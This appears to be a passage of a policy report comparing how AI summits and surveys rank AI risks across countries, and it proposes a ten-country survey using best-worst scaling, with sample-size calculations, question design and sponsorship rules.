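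CADE, a civil society project, lists the recurring themes as AI divides, skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. The next table compares the weight of four subjects in the Bletchley text and in the three processes of 2026. The entries for New Delhi and Geneva are based on accounts by South Centre and CADE.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 | Geneva, 2026 |
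|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Minor | Central | Central | Central |
| Jobs | Hardly mentioned | Mainly training | Substantial, with uncertain conclusions | Not among the listed themes |
| Misuse | Central | Within a broader theme | Central | Mainly through the protection of children |
| Loss of control | Central | No separate theme | Central | Not among the listed themes, but a co-chair stressed human oversight |

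Access gained the most attention. Loss of control received less attention than before in the two diplomatic meetings, but not in the scientific report. Neither diplomatic text made jobs central, though many people in developing countries worry about them. This is further evidence that the new agendas follow governments' aims more closely than public fears.

Comparing Geneva with a smaller meeting held the same summer avoids the effect of changes since 2023. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes talks among advanced economies, hosted by France, with India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea as partners. The talks produced commitments on children's safety, including measures against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Their other main subjects were secure supply chains, sharing information about AI incidents, and infrastructure. Geneva also stressed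 protecting children but gave more attention to AI divides and building skills. These differences are modest evidence that membership affects priorities.

Even a large change in what governments discuss may have little effect on the companies that build AI. The panel reports that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that those firms make many decisions about safeguards and release internally.

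### Asking people in 70 countries

Consulting the public directly is one way to avoid relying on delegates. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tries to do this with its Global Dialogues. According to its *How the World Lives with AI*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds during 2025. Every other month, they answered questions through an AI-assisted system designed to record their reasons as well as their opinions. The organisation publishes the data for anyone to use.

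The method could strengthen the weak third step. Suppose the UN panel were preparing a brief on AI and work. It could first consult people in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia. If some of them feared lower earnings more than losing their jobs, the panel's scientists could look for evidence on earnings, though the consultation would not determine what that evidence showed.

The sample is too small to give reliable results for individual countries. If 6,000 people were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 86 participants for the whole year, or about 12 per round. Even a random sample of 86 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

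The participants also seem to use AI far more than most people. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the sample as globally representative and reports that 43% use AI for emotional support every week. If 43% of the world's adults did so, that would be well over two billion people, but the UN panel estimates that just over a billion people use conversational AI weekly for any purpose. The results are therefore a poor guide to the views of the quarter of humanity still offline.

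The published overview gives only worldwide figures on risk and does not compare regions. Of the participants, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, while 28% expected it to make them easier to find. Yet 53% thought AI would improve their community's well-being, and 23% thought AI would harm it. 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. These findings add emotional dependence to the list of possible priorities, but they do not show whether people in developing countries rank it differently.

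The overview is meant to help governments and AI developers make decisions, but it names no law, company policy or international text that changed because of the dialogues. It also reports that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their government's representatives. This complicates the case for consultation, because people with so little faith in politicians may welcome a direct say or may doubt that anyone would listen.

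### Present harms, similar rankings and the evidence of danger

South Centre's account suggests that fuller participation would move priorities towards access and the problems that poorer countries already face. New Delhi and Geneva are evidence for the shift towards access. There is also strong evidence of neglected present harms. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticide" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. Tigrinya speakers are more likely to notice such an error than a committee that works in English.

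But widening access to AI and preventing its present harms are different priorities, and they can conflict. Cheap AI tools would help a clinic in Burkina Faso, but they would also help anyone there who wanted to make sexual deepfakes of a classmate. New Delhi gave much more attention to spreading AI than to preventing harm from it. Not all advocates for developing countries put future dangers second. Abungu and Iradukunda, for example, argue for preparing for them now.

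A sceptic could argue that wider participation would hardly change priorities, because the rankings are so similar. Western and non-Western experts largely agreed in the Pulse Check, and a rogue AI ranked the same on Ipsos's list in every country. The UN panel's attention to loss of control also supports this argument.

This argument is persuasive for broad categories of risk but weaker for the choice of remedies. Fraud can rank equally high in Britain and Kenya and still need different rules in each country. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A safeguard that an American company tests only in English, on bank transfers, could miss it. The panel also reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Wider participation could therefore change what governments do about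 fraud even if fraud's rank stayed the same.

The third position is that opinion should not set risk priorities at all. A vote cannot settle a question of fact, such as whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and many voters would barely have heard of AI. Bengio took a related view of the panel's own role. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, he said that making policy recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

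The UN panel says that economic studies of AI concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Neither result is strong evidence about how AI affects a typist in Lagos. If governments act only on harms that researchers have measured, they will neglect places where few researchers work. The panel adds that evidence about fast-moving dangers may arrive too late to use.

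People also cannot rank risks from evidence alone, because they have to judge what matters. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of harming everyone in a country, and another is certain to harm one person in a hundred. The expected number of victims is the same, but some people would put the possible catastrophe first and others the certain harm. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, written for Global Observatory by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University, similarly argues that countries differ in their exposure to AI and in how much risk they will accept. She suggests that the panel could begin with a global assessment and later add national ones, which governments might carry out themselves and report to the UN, as they already do for epidemics.

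National assessments would also miss some risks. Fournier-Tombs reasons that a country that uses little AI faces little risk from it, but some risks come from AI built or used elsewhere. Outsourced jobs can disappear because a foreign client adopts AI, and an AI system that escapes control could do damage far from the country that built it. Scientists are better placed to trace such dangers across borders, but the choice between a certain small harm and an unlikely catastrophe depends on values, on which ordinary people in developing countries have as much right to be heard as academics in rich ones.

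## How to design a survey that could settle the question

No existing survey shows whether people in particular developing countries rank loss of control, misuse and everyday harms differently from people in Western countries. A new survey could show this if it had about three times the usual number of respondents per country and made them choose between risks.

### How many people, and where

Suppose 35% of Kenyans and 40% of Canadians worry more about losing control of AI than about criminals misusing it. The number of people needed in each country to detect that five-point gap is:

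(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if people in the two countries held the same views, one survey in 20 would wrongly show a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four surveys in five would detect a real five-point gap. The second bracket measures how much answers vary within each country.

This formula assumes that the pollster picks every person separately, but door-to-door interviewers save travel by questioning several people in each village. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview in a village adds less than the first. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance:

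design effect = 1 + (interviews per village − 1) × similarity of neighbours

With ten interviews per village and a similarity of 0.11 between neighbours' answers (1 would mean they always agree), the design effect is about 2, so the survey needs twice as many people as a simple random sample would, or about 2,900 per country.

Gallup typically interviews 1,000 people. A sample of that size would detect the five-point gap 64% of the time if the pollster picked each person separately, but only 37% of the time with a design effect of 2.

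Weighting also increases the variance. The World Poll design effects in Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* account for weighting but not for the similarity of neighbours. The table uses figures from the poll's first round, in 2005 and 2006. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

| Country | Interviews | Design effect of weighting | Equivalent simple random sample |
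|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1,180 | 1.38 | 860 |
| Brazil | 1,029 | 1.31 | 790 |
| India | 2,100 | 2.88 | 730 |
| Nigeria | 1,000 | 1.47 | 680 |
| Kenya | 1,000 | 2.33 | 430 |
| Netherlands | 1,000 | 2.58 | 390 |

Gallup's samples may be more efficient now, but assuming a design effect of 2 is not especially cautious. Gallup advises people making critical decisions to consider allowing for the design effect.

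The survey should use a probability sample of all adults. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of 112 AI surveys used one, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

Ten countries would be enough: India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Indonesia and a low-income country such as Rwanda, plus the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany. Including several Western countries would show whether they share a single ranking from which developing countries could differ. Interviewing 2,900 people in each country would take 29,000 interviews, well below the roughly 45,000 that Pew conducted in 37 countries in 2026.

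All respondents should answer the risk questions by the same method. If Kenyans speak to an interviewer while Canadians tap a screen, the method itself could cause a difference in their answers. Interviewers could hand each person a tablet that plays the questions aloud in the local language, so that people who cannot read can also answer in private. Fieldwork should take place in the same few weeks everywhere, because a frightening news story could otherwise affect answers in only some countries.

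### Testing the questions first

Gallup's preparations for its 2026 World Poll show what can go wrong with questions about AI. In November and December 2025, its interviewers tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, including both users and non-users of AI. Lau and Nugroho write that the interviewers asked participants what they thought each question meant and how they arrived at their answers.

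Most respondents took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped, so Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and the names of tools known in each country.

That definition is easier to understand, but it could skew people's answers about risk. Someone who has just heard that AI writes text and makes pictures may not think of software that refuses loans or controls a power station. A risk survey should add one or two such uses to the definition.

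Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African businessman was proud to call ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people because it knows their weaknesses. Others were calm about their own future but worried about young people starting work. So Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

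In one of Gallup's 48 interviews, an Indian who knew of AI but had never used it explained that AI tools improve with more training data. Answers like that persuaded Gallup that it could ask non-users about their attitudes, but it is still checking how well they understand the questions. The interviews were few, and none took place in a low-income country. A risk survey should include about 20 in each country, some of them with people who have never heard of AI. Interviewers should ask people to repeat each question in their own words, because people tend to say yes when asked whether they understood.

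Gallup released its first results, from 37 countries, in September 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that 81% of people in the median country were aware of AI tools. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in every surveyed country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 most expected it to be good for their country.

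Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He named the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as other countries where worry is high, but he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. Egypt and Palestine are exceptions, though he suggested that hardship there may affect how people feel about everything, including AI.

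The results for all 140 countries will not settle how people rank the risks. Gallup measures awareness, use, feelings, expected effects and trust, and none of these shows whether someone fears a scam more than an AI system that nobody can stop. Some people also tend to say yes whatever the question, which can distort the answers to yes-or-no questions about feelings.

### Choosing the most and least worrying risk

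Rating scales can mislead even when people understand the question, because people in different countries use them differently. Ipsos' *When difference doesn't mean different* (2026) gives the example of scores for satisfaction with banks, which were typically high in Latin America and the United States, middling in Europe and low in Asia.

In best-worst scaling, the interviewer shows a few risks at a time and the respondent picks the most and least worrying, so no rating scale is needed. For example, Wanjiru, an invented respondent in Nakuru, sees four risks, three at a time: scams, job loss, criminals using AI to shut down the phone networks (misuse), and an AI system shutting down the networks against orders (loss of control).

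| Risks shown | Most worrying | Least worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, job loss, misuse | Scams | Misuse |
| Scams, job loss, loss of control | Scams | Loss of control |
| Scams, misuse, loss of control | Scams | Misuse |
| Job loss, misuse, loss of control | Job loss | Misuse |

Each risk gains one point every time a respondent picks it as most worrying and loses one every time she picks it as least worrying. One respondent's scores might be +3 for scams, +1 for job loss, −1 for loss of control and −3 for misuse. The researchers then average each risk's score across all respondents in the country.

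If Wanjiru tends to say yes, she might call all four risks "very worrying" on an ordinary scale, and her answers wouldn't show how she ranks them. Here she has to reject one risk each time she chooses another, so her scores always add up to zero. It also doesn't matter if she tends to pick the ends of a scale, and translators don't need an equivalent for "somewhat worried".

Some people always pick the first option, so the tablet should shuffle the order of the risks. People who answer at random pull all the scores towards zero. In this example each pair of risks appears twice, so the researchers can spot respondents who contradict themselves.

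The full survey should cover seven risks, and seven groups of three are enough for each respondent to compare every pair. With the risks labelled A to G, the groups are ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Each risk appears three times, and each pair appears together exactly once. Respondents pick the most and least worrying risk in each group, which puts all three in order. The survey can then measure directly how many people find loss of control more worrying than misuse. Splitting scams into two items would hardly affect that figure, though it could change an ordinary ranking.

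Best-worst scaling cannot show how worried people are overall. Someone very worried about all seven risks and someone barely worried about any could make the same choices, so the questionnaire also needs separate questions about each risk.

### The questionnaire

The interviewer should first ask what people have heard about AI, then read out the definition, and then ask an open question before mentioning any harm. The table gives the order.

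| Step | Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What, if anything, worries you about AI? | The respondent's own words |
| 2 | Which of these three risks worries you most, and which least? | Seven rounds of best-worst scaling |
| 3 | How likely is each risk in this country in the next ten years? | None to ten stones on a card |
| 4 | How bad would it be if it happened? | Five steps, from "not bad" to "a disaster for the country" |
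| 5 | Which risks should the government work on first? | Ten coins to divide among the seven |
| 6 | Control items | Same forms as steps 3 and 4 |

Asking respondents to divide ten coins among the risks shows what they would give up, because they have to make trade-offs as a ministry does with its budget. A woman who puts six coins on scams has only four left for the other risks. At least two people should sort the answers to the open question into categories without knowing which country they came from.

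Four of the seven risks are everyday harms: a scam with a cloned voice, a job lost to AI, a fake video that people believe, and a computer that wrongly refuses a loan. Two are large-scale misuse, one by criminals who attack the phone networks and one by terrorists who use AI to make a disease. The last is loss of control. All seven descriptions should be equally long and equally plain, because a vivid one attracts more votes. These two have 20 words each in English:

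- "Criminals use an AI system to shut down the country's phone networks. Nobody can find a way to stop them."
- "An AI system ignores orders and shuts down the country's phone networks. Nobody can find a way to stop it."

The damage is the same in both versions, so a preference for one should reflect the cause. An electricity failure would work less well, because power cuts are routine in Lagos and rare in Berlin. But keeping the damage equal leaves out what many people fear most about loss of control, that it could be far worse than any crime. A random half of the sample could therefore judge versions in which most people in the world die. Each half would be big enough to detect a gap of about seven points between countries.

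The control items should include an unlikely event that has nothing to do with AI and a danger that is familiar everywhere, such as road accidents. At least one awareness question should ask about an AI product that does not exist. Dreksler and colleagues report that when Ipsos asked about an invented politician in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about them. Every question should also let people answer "I don't know", an option that Dreksler and colleagues found in only 11% of AI survey questions.

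A general question about hope and concern would help link the results to older surveys, but its wording matters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. In Pew's survey, 37% of people chose the middle answer it offered, and only 9% were mainly excited. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones. Giving different versions of the question to random halves of each country's sample would show whether that country's result also holds when the wording changes.

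### A matching survey of experts

Experts should judge the same seven risks in the same words as the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) shows that this is possible. Its survey asked 120 AI experts and 400 voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from discrimination to human extinction. But the voters were all American, and 120 experts are too few to compare regions.

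Detecting a ten-point gap between experts in two regions, such as 35% in one and 45% in the other, takes about 370 respondents from each region. The UN's Pulse Check had 67 from Africa. If 14% of those invited reply, as in the AI Impacts survey, the organisers would have to invite about 2,650 African experts. There may be no list that long, in which case they would have to raise the response rate or settle for detecting only larger gaps.

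The quotas should be based on where people work, not their nationality. Within each region, half the places could go to people who build or study AI systems and half to people who deal with the consequences, such as bank fraud investigators, labour economists and digital rights lawyers. Otherwise, in a sample of African lawyers and German engineers, a difference between professions could look like a difference between regions.

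The organisers should publish how many people they invited and how many replied in each region and profession. They should also telephone a random sample of those who did not reply and ask only which risk worries them most. If their answers differ sharply from those of the people who replied, the main results are unreliable.

### What would count as a difference

Ten countries and seven risks allow hundreds of comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. Even 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level carry a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers should therefore publish their main comparison, and the rules for interpreting it, before fieldwork begins. The natural choice is the share of people who find loss of control more worrying than criminal misuse.

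They also need a rule for deciding when two countries are similar, because failing to find a difference does not show that they are. Showing that a gap is smaller than five points takes slightly more people than detecting a five-point gap, about 3,200 per country with a design effect of 2. With that sample, a measured gap of more than about 3.4 points would show that the countries differ, and a gap of less than about 2.2 points would show that they are similar. A gap between those two values would leave the question open.

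The table applies these rules to Kenya.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Kenya's share is more than 3.4 points below that of all four Western countries | Supports the claim that loss of control is a more Western worry |
| Kenya's share is within 2.2 points of all four | Refutes a difference of five points or more |
| Kenya's share is more than 3.4 points above that of all four | Kenyans differ from Westerners, but in the opposite direction to the claim |
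| Kenya differs from some of the four and resembles others | There is no single Western ranking for Kenya to differ from |
| The gap appears only among Kenyans who had never heard of AI | The difference may come from unfamiliarity with AI |

The researchers should reach a separate conclusion for each developing country. They can apply the same rules to the number of coins people give each risk, a measure that matters more to a government, but they should label that a second test.

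### Cost and sponsors

Surveying 3,200 people in each of ten countries would require 32,000 interviews. Prices vary widely, but at an assumed average of $50 per interview, fieldwork would cost $1.6 million. Volunteers from online panels might cost $5 each, or $160,000 in all, but the panels would leave out most of the people whose views are unknown. If money is short, dropping countries is better than shrinking every sample. Surveying 3,200 people in each of five countries could answer the question for those five, but halving the sample in all ten might leave it unanswered in every country.

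Adding questions to an existing survey would be cheaper than running a new one. Gallup's face-to-face interviews last about an hour and its telephone interviews about half an hour, so a short set of questions might fit. The sponsor would still have to pay for extra respondents.

AI companies such as Google and Microsoft sponsor surveys and have a stake in the results. Dreksler and colleagues point to medical research, where industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour the industry, and warn that sponsors can also influence which subjects a survey covers.

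Other sponsors may also prefer certain results. A charity that campaigns against human extinction might welcome a high figure for loss of control, a development agency might want to hear that people need access to AI, and a government might prefer to leave out surveillance. The safest arrangement is a common fund with several sponsors who want different answers. Their contract should give them no say over the wording of the questions and no right to delay publication. Researchers in the countries surveyed should write the questions together, and anyone should be able to download the questionnaire, the translations and the anonymous answers.

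The fund should also pay for a second round. Dreksler and colleagues found that few AI surveys have reliable long-term funding. One of the best, a monthly survey of 1,000 Germans, ran only from 2020 to 2024.
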